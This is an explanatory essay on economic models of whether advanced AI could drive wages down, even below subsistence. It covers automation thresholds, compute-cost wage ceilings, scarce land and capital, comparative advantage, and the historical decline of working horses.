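In Restrepo's model, a worker's pay falls to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work only after AI can do every task the worker can do. Korinek and Suh found that wages could fall to the level of a machine's earnings sooner, while some tasks still required people.

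In the model, tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task up to some level of computation, and people can do all tasks. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does not make up for doing too little of another. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, measured so that one unit does as much work as one person, and L the number of workers.

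While automation is limited, machines spread over the automated tasks supply more work per task than people supply on the rest. Human work is then the scarce ingredient and earns more than capital does. As Φ rises, the same machines cover more tasks and the same people crowd into fewer. The two supplies are equal when

Φ = K / (K + L).

Beyond that threshold, the tasks that only people can do don't employ everyone. Some people have to work on tasks that machines also do, where they earn only what a machine earns. Since any worker can do any task in the basic model, competition lowers everyone's wage to that level, the marginal product of capital. With equal amounts of capital and labor, the threshold is reached when machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital as labor, when they can do 91 percent.

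Korinek and Suh's formula for wages gives the following figures for an economy with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are strong complements. Output and wages are given as multiples of their level before any automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
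| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages almost sevenfold, but the last eight percentage points of automation erase the entire gain, a fall of about 85 percent. Workers in this economy could see their pay rise through four-fifths of the process, with no warning of the fall in the wage data. The fall is this steep because the model assumes strong complements and abundant capital. With weaker complements and less capital, wages peak lower and fall more gently.

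In practice capital also grows, which moves the threshold up and makes labor scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of it, starting with 61 percent of tasks automated and a threshold of about 82 percent:

- If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows about 2 percent a year and wages rise forever.
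- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If AI automates a large batch of tasks quickly but a long tail remains, wages collapse, then start rising again around year nine, once enough capital has built up.

The collapse need not be permanent, even after full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, if AI also does research, technology improves so fast that wages rise along with output, although labor's share keeps falling. They also show that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge. If workers differ in how easily AI can replace them, an ever-smaller group of superstars in the model gets rising pay while most workers lose.

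### Whether physical work keeps wages up

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground or picking up a cup, can be much harder for computers than arithmetic or logic. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds it into Restrepo's model by assuming that physical work takes vastly more compute than mental work, and that AI can never do some essential physical tasks.

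If mental and physical work each earn a fixed share of income (the multiplying formula again, with an exponent of β on physical work), and only people can do the physical part, labor's share settles at β instead of zero. With β at one half, workers receive half of all income however much compute there is. Their pay also has no ceiling. If compute grows 22 percent a year, as in Bara's example, output and wages both grow about 10 percent a year.

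This result holds only if α is infinite or compute stops growing. If α is finite, however large, growing compute will eventually be enough for AI to do the work. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as an hour of mental work. AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92 years, and labor's share falls from 100 percent to 50 percent and then to zero.

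Bara's dates are not reliable. He treats an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, about 10^22 calculations per second, as the total for the year, which makes the total about 31.5 million times too small. With the correct total, AI could take over the physical work after about 6 years instead of 92. He also assumes a workforce of only half a million people, who work a billion hours a year in total. With 3.5 billion workers, AI would need 50 years, or 14 if compute doubled every year.

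Bara says he is relaxing an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but in Restrepo's model that cost, α, already varies by task. They actually disagree about whether machines will never be able to do some essential physical work. Physics seems unlikely to rule any of it out, because the human body does all of it on about 100 watts. A law requiring a human, or customers who will accept nothing else, could have the same effect as a physical limit, but only if the economy could not grow without the work.

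Moravec's paradox works much better as an argument about timing. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and AI needs 20 chip-hours to do what a person does in an hour, the wage for that work is capped at $40 an hour. People who can do it may earn a good living for years after office work has become cheap.

### Does the chip market already set office pay?

Siqi Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that the labor market has already lost control of the price of much mental work. It is tempting to think of AI agents as an endless supply of free workers who drive wages to zero. But agents need chips, and chips are limited and cost money. Zhu therefore treats agents as a way of turning compute into labor, and derives a ceiling of

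λ × k × r

where r is the rent of a chip-hour, k is the number of chip-hours an agent needs for an hour of its work, and λ is the number of agent hours it takes to match one human hour. The product λ × k is the same thing as Restrepo's α. If the wage is higher than the ceiling, companies use only agents. If it is lower, they use only people. Both can work on the same task only when the two are equal.

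Zhu illustrates the ceiling with rough 2024–25 figures. A small model might need 0.05 chip-hours and a frontier model 1, chips rent for $2 to $5 an hour, and λ runs from 0.5 to 2. The resulting ceilings range from $0.05 to $10 an hour, and eight of the nine are below the US poverty guideline of $7.98 an hour. Zhu concludes that the ceiling already limits wages for high-volume tasks such as sorting documents and writing summaries.

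Actual pay is still far above these numbers. American call center workers earn about $17 an hour, and freelancers in occupations exposed to AI earned only about 5 percent less than others after generative AI arrived. Zhu's ceiling assumes that an agent's work is a perfect substitute for a person's, which is not yet true of most whole jobs.

In the earlier programming example, AI does an hour's worth of coding for $1.73, including failed attempts, but an engineer has to spend 20 minutes checking it. An engineer who only checks can therefore deliver three hours' worth of code in an hour. If customers pay $41.73 for each hour's worth, the engineer still earns 3 × ($41.73 − $1.73) = $120 an hour. If the price drops to $20, the engineer earns about $55, and if demand for software grows enough to keep the price at $60, about $175. As long as people have to do the checking, their pay depends on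 the demand for software and the supply of engineers, and the chip market sets only the $1.73 cost of the AI's work.

Zhu separates tasks that AI can take over from those that become more valuable alongside it, such as handling clients or deciding strategy. A junior paralegal might spend 80 percent of her time on tasks AI can take over, and a senior litigator 30 percent. If that work is worth $2 an hour and the rest $60, the paralegal's average hour is worth $13.60 and the litigator's $42.60. The paralegal could raise her average by spending all her time on the $60 work, but only if the firm has enough of it.

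Zhu also points out that comparative advantage keeps people employed without raising this ceiling, and that a tax on compute would raise it. If a tax pushed the rent from $2 to $3, the ceiling on every task that AI can take over would rise by half. In the short run, though, chip owners might absorb much of the tax, because they can't quickly cut the number of chips.

When the cost of AI caps wages at a few cents an hour, the cap may never appear in wage data. Workers in rich countries won't sort documents for $0.10 an hour, because that is below their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept given their other means of living. They leave the job, and the pay of those who stay can hold steady or even rise, because they do work that AI still gets wrong.

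## Whether scarce land, energy and capital push wages below subsistence

If AI could do every job, companies could keep adding AI workers until something else ran short, such as factories, electricity or land. Each extra worker would then add less than the one before, and since people would be doing the same work as the machines, their pay would fall too. Barnett built his case that wages could drop below subsistence on this idea. It has four premises:

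1. AGI can replace people in every kind of work, so building more of it affects wages in the same way as adding workers.
2. Production needs some inputs that are hard or impossible to expand through investment.
3. Technology cannot improve forever.
4. Keeping an AI system running will eventually cost less than keeping a person alive.

A thought experiment shows why the second premise matters. If the whole Earth were copied, with every worker, tool and field, the two Earths together would produce twice as much as one, and wages would stay the same. If only the workers and tools were copied, output would less than double, because twice as many workers would share the same fields. Economists call this decreasing returns to scale. Land is the usual example of a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot expand. Barnett argues that ordinary capital could also act as a fixed factor for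 a while. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job.

He points out that productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also notes that people get tired and lose concentration. An AI without those weaknesses would produce more per unit of energy even on hardware no more efficient than the human body.

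Barnett guesses, without using a model, that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people and a reluctance to trust AI with management. He also thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. The limits of technology are far off, so his guess for 2045 depends mostly on AI workers multiplying faster than the factories and railways they need.

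### How much extra labor it would take

Barnett's full formula adds capital to labor and land. With illustrative exponents, it is

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

where Y is output, A is technology, L is people plus AI workers, K is capital and W is land. Labor earns 60 percent of income, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent. The wage is then

w = 0.6 × A × K^0.3 × W^0.1 / L^0.4

Starting from a wage of $30 an hour, with land and technology unchanged, the results are:

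| What grows | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Capital 100-fold | 4 times | $119 |
| Labor and capital 100-fold | 63 times | $18.93 |
| Labor 100-fold, capital tenfold | 32 times | $9.49 |
| Labor 100-fold | 16 times | $4.75 |

Scarce land alone lowers wages modestly. If labor expands 100-fold and capital keeps pace, the wage falls by 37 percent, but if capital stays fixed, it falls by 84 percent, to well below the realistic American subsistence cost of about $8.

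By the same formula, a $30 wage falls to $8, a 3.75-fold drop, if labor alone grows by a factor of 3.75^(1/0.4), or about 27. If capital grows in proportion to labor, both have to grow by a factor of 3.75^(1/0.1), or about 550,000. That would take about 19 years even if both doubled every year.

### Whether enough AI workers could exist by 2045

A 27-fold increase in labor would mean adding about 92 billion AI workers to today's 3.5 billion human workers. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million AI researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That capacity had doubled roughly every ten months for six years. At the same pace, it would support 92 billion AI workers in about 11 years.

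This calculation uses a low estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15 calculations a second. Restrepo's range goes up to 10^18, which would add ten doublings and delay the date to about 2045. The calculation also covers only mental work, and most physical work would need robots as well.

Electricity may be a tighter limit. If each AI worker needed one chip drawing 1,000 watts, 92 billion AI workers would use 92 terawatts, more than four times the world's current energy use of about 20 terawatts. Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would have to cover 9.2 million square kilometres, about the area of the Sahara, to generate this power. Adding that supply within 11 years would require the world's energy supply to grow about 17 percent a year. If each AI worker needed as much computing power as the high estimate for the human brain, today's chips would need nearly all the sunlight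 that reaches the Earth's surface.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) describes a simulation with a similar pace, in which energy demand grows 15 percent a year with AI and 2 percent without it. Non-renewable stocks eventually run out, leaving only renewable energy, and slower growth only delays this. The growth rates are assumptions, and the simulation does not include wages. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground. At 2 percent growth, demand would match that sunlight in about 425 years, and at 15 percent in about 57.

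Trammell and Korinek conclude that a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and their share is not rising appreciably. Rare-earth metals are spread thinly through the Earth's crust, so miners can extract more as long as they have the energy. For the next few decades, then, energy behaves more like capital than land, because people can expand the supply a great deal, though power plants and grids take time to build.

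### What better technology does

Wages in the formula rise in proportion to A, the level of technology. To keep the wage at $30 after labor and capital both grow 100-fold, A has to rise by 58 percent, or 2.3 percent a year over 20 years. If only labor grows 100-fold, A has to rise 6.3-fold, or 9.6 percent a year.

Better technology also makes it worthwhile to build more machines, which brings the crowding back. Trammell and Korinek work out the long-run balance when investors keep putting a constant share of output into machines that can replace people. If land earns 10 percent of income and technology improves 1 percent a year, output grows 10 percent a year. The stock of machines grows at the same rate, which lowers wages by 1 percent a year. Better technology raises them by the same amount, so wages stay flat.

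If technology stops improving, wages stop falling once an extra machine no longer earns enough to cover its wear and the return investors want, because investors then stop adding machines. Suppose they want 4 percent a year and a machine loses 10 percent of its value annually. A machine that costs $100,000 and does one person's work then has to earn $14,000 a year, or $7 an hour over 2,000 hours, plus the cost of its energy. Leaving energy aside, human pay would settle above $8 an hour only if the machine cost more than about $114,000, or about $343,000 if it worked 6,000 hours a year. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on his premise that AI has a low running cost, because crowding lowers wages but can push them below what a person needs only if machines are cheap.

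If automation is slow enough, investment can keep wages rising forever, but a fixed factor such as land can prevent this. In a simulation of slow automation with a fixed factor that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, people earn no more than machines do, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do. But the simulation leaves out technological progress other than automation, and that progress is the force most likely to keep wages up.

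### Dearer food

So far, the subsistence cost has stayed fixed at $8, but the land that AI needs for power and data centers could also grow food. When labor and capital both grow 100-fold in the example, land rent rises 63-fold, while workers and machines become 37 percent cheaper. The price of a product whose cost is 10 percent land stays the same, but food or housing whose cost is 30 percent land becomes 2.5 times as expensive.

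Suppose half of the $8 goes on food and housing of that kind. After the 100-fold expansion, subsistence costs about $14 an hour, while the wage is $18.93. The wage equals the cost of subsistence, at a little under $17 an hour, when labor and capital have grown about 330-fold rather than 550,000-fold. If land makes up 20 percent of the cost of food and housing, the two are equal at about 3,900-fold.

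Land's share in food production therefore matters far more than its share in the whole economy. If land earned 5 percent of total income, bringing the wage down to a fixed $8 would take a 300-billion-fold expansion. If land's share in food and housing were 30 percent, wages would still fall below subsistence after about a 425-fold expansion.

A commenter on one of the replies to Barnett argued that a worker cannot afford a field if the same field could power enough AI systems to do her job many times over. About 700 square metres of an average wheat field feeds one person. The same area covered with solar panels could power about seven chips around the clock.

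Another commenter answered that AI can use places where people can't live, such as platforms over the ocean. Solar panels work in deserts where wheat won't grow, and *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* treats collecting sunlight in space as the next step if demand keeps growing. Farmers could also use cheap labor and machines to grow more on each field. Food would become much more expensive only if AI took over farmland faster than yields improved.

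### The no-AI zone

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that total wages cannot fall. A small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they make as much per person as they used to. If workers now earned less than that in the wider economy, moving this group would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so no such move can raise it, and workers as a group must earn at least as much as before.

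The proof assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If other inputs are scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them, and the proof fails. In the example, a zone that produces $100 of goods before AGI pays $60 in wages, $30 for capital and $10 for land. After the economy's labor and capital grow 100-fold, the same land rents for $631, more than six times the value of the zone's output.

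Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, people would still gain, because they own the land as well as their labor. In the example, the wages of the original workforce fall from $60 to $38, but land rents rise from $10 to $631, so their combined income grows from $70 to $669. This argument works for humanity as a whole, but a worker who owns no land would earn over a third less and pay higher rent.

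### Whether wages fall only under unusual conditions

One critic of Barnett's essay asked why he treated AI as extra labor rather than capital, since it is a machine. In the formula, a 100-fold increase in capital raises the wage to $119. Power looms and trains also replaced workers, yet wages rose. The critic expects AI to take over different jobs at different times, while people move into managing AI workers and take more leisure.

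Whether a machine still needs people matters more than how it is classified. Trains made drivers and loaders more productive because trains could not run without them. A system that needs no people adds to L in the formula. The critic gives good reasons to expect a gradual change, but they do not show what would happen to pay afterwards.

The critic also called it absurd to worry about wages once technology reaches its physical limits, since people would by then have everything they needed. Barnett would partly agree, because he distinguishes wages from welfare and expects that people could live comfortably on investments, state benefits or charity. But as a commenter pointed out, someone with no wealth and no help could still starve.

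The economist Philip Trammell set out the conditions more fully. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025), he looked at what happens when AI and robots can make everything people consume, capital becomes abundant, and the technology that makes workers more productive stands still:

| | Machines replace people easily but imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
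|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns to scale | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant returns to scale | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing returns to scale | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell thinks people who expect wages to collapse often leave out a necessary assumption, that returns are decreasing. They ask why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour, but the owner of a kilowatt-hour that productive can charge a lot for it, and the worker need not lose anything. He compares robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who don't change wages once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. He considers constant returns a reasonable approximation today because natural resources earn a small share of income.

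Trammell and Korinek give a more exact condition for the top left cell of the table. If only machines improve, wages fall when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines exceeds 1 divided by the fixed factor's share of income. With land as the fixed factor, earning 5 percent of income, the elasticity has to be above 20. If factories and power plants can't keep up either, the fixed inputs earn 40 percent in the example, and wages fall when the elasticity is above 2.5.

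Scarce skills can also be the fixed factor. People who have them then earn more as machines multiply, while everyone else's pay falls.

In the comments on Trammell's post, Joshua Blake said wages seemed to need a "weird combination of conditions" even to fall, whereas Barnett had presented wages below subsistence as fairly likely. Barnett replied that the conditions were almost exactly the ones he had laid out, and that he found them fairly plausible. Trammell said he was not taking a stand on how likely they were.

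In October 2025, Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, put the case more strongly in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They wrote that economic theory points to a collapse in wages, perhaps to below subsistence, even as most people become much better off. Trammell's table shows that theory points to such a collapse only with further assumptions about returns to scale and how completely machines can replace people.

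Theory is even less help in predicting where wages would end up. Korinek and Suh estimated future wages by fitting a formula to today's economy, then making machines perfect substitutes for people while holding the formula's other parameter fixed. Trammell calls this misguided because holding a different combination of parameters fixed would fit today's economy equally well and could give a completely different wage.

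### When capital moves away from workers

In his exchange with Barnett, Trammell added that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because wages can also fall without a shortage of land. Workers depend on tools, vehicles and buildings, and their owners could invest in robots instead.

Trammell and Korinek model an economy with two sectors, one where robots work alone and one where people work with equipment. Investors move money between the two until a dollar earns the same in both. As robots become more productive, investors fund only the most valuable equipment for people, so each worker has less to work with and the wage falls. If equipment earns 30 percent of income in the human sector and investors have already begun to build robots, doubling the robots' productivity cuts the wage by 26 percent.

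Bringing a $30 wage down to $8 this way requires robots about 22 times as productive as when investors first built them. If capital earned 10 percent a year when those first robots were built, it would then earn about 220 percent, so robots could build more than two copies of themselves a year. An economy that reinvested 30 percent of its output at that return would double in size in about 16 months. This mechanism could lower wages much sooner than scarce land could, but pushing them below subsistence would take extraordinary growth.

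Wages fall only if technology also favors robots heavily. They rise if the technology that helps people improves at more than about 43 percent of the rate at which robots improve. If robots get 10 percent better each year, the technology that helps people must improve by about 4.3 percent a year to keep wages from falling.

Restrepo's no-AI zone does not protect workers here, because people in his pre-AI economy produce without any capital. Real workers could keep producing as before only if the owners of capital left their equipment in the zone, and those owners would earn more by selling it and buying robots.

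## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it does not

Economists who doubt that AI will impoverish workers often cite comparative advantage, a principle from trade theory. A producer has an absolute advantage in work it can do with less effort than others, and a comparative advantage in work for which it gives up less of its other work than others would. AI might one day have an absolute advantage in everything, but it could not have a comparative advantage in everything, because being relatively better at some work means being relatively worse at the rest. People would therefore always have something worth doing, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that they could live on the pay.

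### What Ricardo proved

Ricardo set out the principle in the same 1817 book in which he argued that wages drift towards subsistence. He imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine, and counted the men who had to work for a year to make a given amount of each:

| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 men | 120 men |
| Portugal | 90 men | 80 men |

Portugal needs fewer men than England to make either cloth or wine. But the 90 men who make a unit of cloth in Portugal could have made 1.125 units of wine instead, while England gives up only 0.83 units of wine to make a unit of cloth. If each country makes one unit of each good, they need 390 men in total. If England makes the cloth for both and Portugal makes the wine, they need 360. When they trade a unit of cloth for a unit of wine, England gets its wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth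 for the work of 80 instead of 90.

Ricardo was comparing each country with the same country cut off from trade. He also assumed that capital mostly stays at home. He wrote that if it moved freely, England's capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off with Portugal making both goods, using capital and workers from England. Capital can shift to AI much more easily than Ricardo assumed it could move abroad, because a factory owner can sell equipment that people use and buy robots without sending any money abroad. In Ricardo's example, English workers could have moved to Portugal with the capital, but workers can't move with capital that shifts to AI.

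### Smith's case for well-paid human work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks that most people could have good jobs. He compares AI to an investor who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway. Suppose the investor earns $1,000 an hour from deals and types a letter in half an hour, while the secretary takes an hour and earns $30. If the investor types the letter, he gives up $500 in earnings from deals. That is his opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of his time.

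The secretary has a job because there is only one investor. If he could hire a copy of himself for $10 an hour, the copy would type the letter in half an hour for $5, and the secretary, who takes an hour, would have to work for $5 an hour to compete. Smith responds that copies of an AI need computing power, which is always limited, while human workers don't.

In his main example, a unit of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, and a human doctor can provide one worth $200. The same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. The computing power is therefore better used for engineering, with the human seeing the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

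The price of computing power caps the doctor's pay, as it did the insurance assessor's. Suppose patients value five human appointments as much as one with the AI, so that replacing an hour of the doctor's work takes a fifth of a unit. At $2,000 a unit, replacing that hour costs $400, so she can charge $200 without being replaced. If companies run out of engineering jobs worth $2,000 a unit and the price drops below $1,000, her pay starts to fall too. At $40 a unit she earns $8 an hour, about the American subsistence cost.

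### Will computing power stay scarce enough?

When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith added that his argument holds only if something limits AI that does not limit people, such as a shortage of computing power or legal limits on the land and energy that data centers can use. Readers had objected that computing power would become too cheap for the argument to work. Smith replied that no amount of it would be enough, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of using it rises without limit.

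He is right that the cost never reaches zero, but it does not have to keep rising. The doctor's pay depends on what one more unit of computing power is worth, and that can fall while the total value of computing power grows. In the compute-binding version of Restrepo's model, the value of an extra unit falls to a constant level while output keeps growing. Comparative advantage does not determine whether the resulting pay is enough to live on.

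Even a fixed supply of chips might not keep the price of computing power up. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which machines make most goods very cheaply but some resources stay scarce. It finds that, even if nobody can build more chips, owners of computing power can charge a scarcity premium only while customers want more computation than the existing chips can process.

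Smith cites Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that computing power will stay scarce. At that rate, a factory becomes about 23 times more expensive in 18 years. But by Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since 2007, so rising factory costs have not stopped computing power from becoming abundant.

Chips are also not scarce enough today to protect most office work. At October's rent of $2.74 a chip-hour, an American competing directly with AI could earn the poverty guideline only in work where a chip takes almost three hours to do what a person does in one.

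Smith also argues that people will be rich enough to pay human workers well. If average income reached $10 million a year, he writes, a customer would happily pay $300 for a haircut. But people rarely pay the most they can afford. If a machine cut hair equally well for $5, only customers who wanted a human barber would pay $300. This part of his case therefore relies on customers preferring human workers, which could support some jobs however cheap AI became.

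### Tabarrok's argument from history

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) points out in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of national income for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800. When machines make something cheaper, customers can spend the savings on other things, some of which people make. Companies also invest in more equipment, which makes each worker more productive, and new machines create new kinds of work.

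This record doesn't rule out a later collapse, because in Korinek and Suh's model labor's share also stays high through most of automation, then falls steeply near the end.

Tabarrok's other argument is about competition from talented people. Over three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and global communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of people into the average worker's labor market, many of them better at every task, yet incomes rose. A brilliant engineer can't both work on an assembly line and teach at a university, so less skilled people got the assembly job. Tabarrok expects the same with AGI because it will face limits too.

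The comparison shows that a person who is worse at everything can still be valuable. But an employer who wanted another brilliant engineer had to find one or wait twenty-odd years for someone to grow up and train, whereas a company can copy an AI engineer in minutes if chips are available. Tabarrok's argument, like Smith's, depends on the supply of the better worker staying small compared with the work available. He later conceded that higher wages are not guaranteed, though he still expects technology and investment to make people more productive.

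### A person who gains from trade and still cannot eat

A commenter on Tabarrok's post objected that comparative advantage guaranteed him work, but not enough pay to buy food. An economy with only two goods, meals and reports, shows how this can happen.

A tenant farmer works eight hours a day and needs three meals. On her rented field she can grow 0.5 meals an hour, or four a day. She can also write reports, but each takes her ten hours. An AI system with robots can produce either 20 meals or 20 reports an hour. Since the AI takes as long to produce a report as a meal, one report trades for one meal.

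At first, AI makes her better off. Without trade, she would spend six hours growing three meals and the other two writing a fifth of a report. With trade, she grows four meals, eats three and swaps the fourth for a whole report. If the AI became ten times more productive at making both goods, she would be no better or worse off, because the exchange rate would stay the same.

Then a solar company outbids her for the field, and she has to move to a small, stony plot where she grows only 0.2 meals an hour, or 1.6 meals a day.

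| Land | Trade with AI | Most meals she can get in a day | Reports she gets for each meal she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented field | No | 4 | 0.2 |
| Rented field | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| Stony plot | No | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Stony plot | Yes | 1.6 | 1 |

On the stony plot, trade doubles the number of reports a meal would buy but adds no food. Writing reports for a living would be worse, since a day's work produces 0.8 of a report, which buys 0.8 of a meal. Ricardo's result still holds, because she is better off on that plot with trade than without it. But the result compares trade with self-sufficiency, and she could not be self-sufficient without the field. If she had owned the field, she could have refused to leave or lived on the rent.

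*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a forum post, makes the same point about Ricardo's countries. Trade leaves both countries at least as well off as they would be without it, because either can refuse it and live on its own resources. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want the Portuguese to do the work in which they had a comparative advantage, but he could keep everything they made.

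Comparative advantage therefore determines who should do which work, but not what the work pays. Charles Dillon notes in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that about 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished and 78 percent cannot afford a healthy diet, even though they too have a comparative advantage in something. He argues that if AI labor is cheap enough and easy to multiply, the market price of human labor should approach zero. That goes a little too far, because people's pay would stop falling once it reached the cost of having AI do the same work; the farmer, for example, still earns 0.2 meals an hour.

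Cheaper food could keep her alive. If AI became so good at farming that a report bought 3.75 meals, the 0.8 of a report she can write each day would buy three. But meals take a lot of land to produce and reports take almost none, so competition for land raises the price of meals relative to reports. Her survival depends on whether better farming lowers the price of food faster than rising land rents raise it.

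Smith warns that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. He notes that historians think growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. His case for high wages relies partly on politics, since he expects governments to step in before people starve and favors laws to keep data centers from taking too much land and energy.

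Even the guarantee of some work assumes that hiring people costs nothing beyond their pay. Another commenter on the forum post imagined a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The parent would do better to refuse, even if the toddler worked for free. Likewise, a company might turn down free human work if checking and correcting it cost more than having AI do the job.

### When one partner can make everything

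Under comparative advantage, AI can end up making the same things as people. Restrepo's slides for a 2025 talk take the case of AI making bread and people making wine. As with the power stations, the work left to people becomes so valuable that the owners of the AI eventually use some of their chips to make wine too. Ricardo's theory allows for this, since it requires at least one of two trading countries to specialize, but not both. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

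Suppose a chip-hour can produce 100 loaves or 10 bottles of wine. Once AI makes both, a bottle costs 10 loaves, because at any higher price companies would switch more chips to wine. A person who makes one bottle an hour earns 10 loaves, however many chips there are. That is the most the AI's owners would pay her, and they gain nothing from the trade, since they could make the bottle themselves by giving up 10 loaves.

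Her pay now depends on which kind of work AI gets better at. If it becomes ten times better at baking, a bottle of wine costs 100 loaves and her pay in bread rises tenfold. If it becomes ten times better at making wine instead, a bottle costs one loaf and her pay falls by nine-tenths.

Paul Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, gives a similar example of trade between the United States and China. Trade at first doubles American income per person, from 0.5 to 1.0 on an index that combines two goods. China then becomes 16 times more productive in the good that America exports. This removes the reason for trade, and American income falls back to 0.5. Nobody in the example is unemployed, and the loss lasts as long as the technology stays the same.

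People may be in the position of Samuelson's Americans, because AI companies direct their research at work that people are paid to do. Smith observes that engineers and investors look for things customers will pay for, which are nearly always things people already do. But Samuelson's Americans can fall back on making both goods at home, while the tenant farmer has only her stony plot and 1.6 meals a day.

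## Horses, hand-loom weavers and other workers undercut by machines

Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, but it did not keep them employed. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for them. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railroads had replaced the stagecoach, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). By 1960 only about three million remained.

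*Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025), by an economist who writes as Tim H, explains the long boom in horse employment. Some people expected canals to put horses out of work, because a horse can tow about 50 times as much on a canal as it can pull on a road, but cheaper transport led merchants to ship far more goods. The new railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, but horses were still needed to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

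Canals and railways each took over one of the horse's jobs, but the internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly all of them.

### From 27 million farm horses to three million

Cars and trucks replaced horses first in towns. The number of American horses kept off farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001). Farms kept using horses much longer. In the Department of Agriculture's figures, the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below three million by 1960. Meanwhile, the number of tractors grew to about one million in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960.

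| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

By 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, but tractors supplied most of the pulling power because larger farms tended to buy them first and one tractor could outpull several horses.

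Most of the remaining jobs for horses are ones only a horse can do, such as racing and pony rides. The Department of Agriculture counted 5.3 million horses in 1999, nearly all of them for recreation.

### Breeding stopped before work did

It made sense for a farmer to keep a horse as long as a year of its work was worth more than a year of its feed and care. Raising another made sense only if its work would also cover the cost of feeding it for about three years before it could do a full day's work.

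Suppose a horse does $100 worth of work a year, costs $80 a year to keep and has ten working years ahead of it. Ignoring interest, a buyer would pay $200 for it, so breeding is profitable if raising a colt costs $150. If tractors cut the value of the horse's work by 10 percent, to $90 a year, its price halves to $100 and breeding loses money. But a farmer who already owns the horse still gains $10 a year by using it, and will keep it until the value of its work has fallen by more than 20 percent, to below $80.

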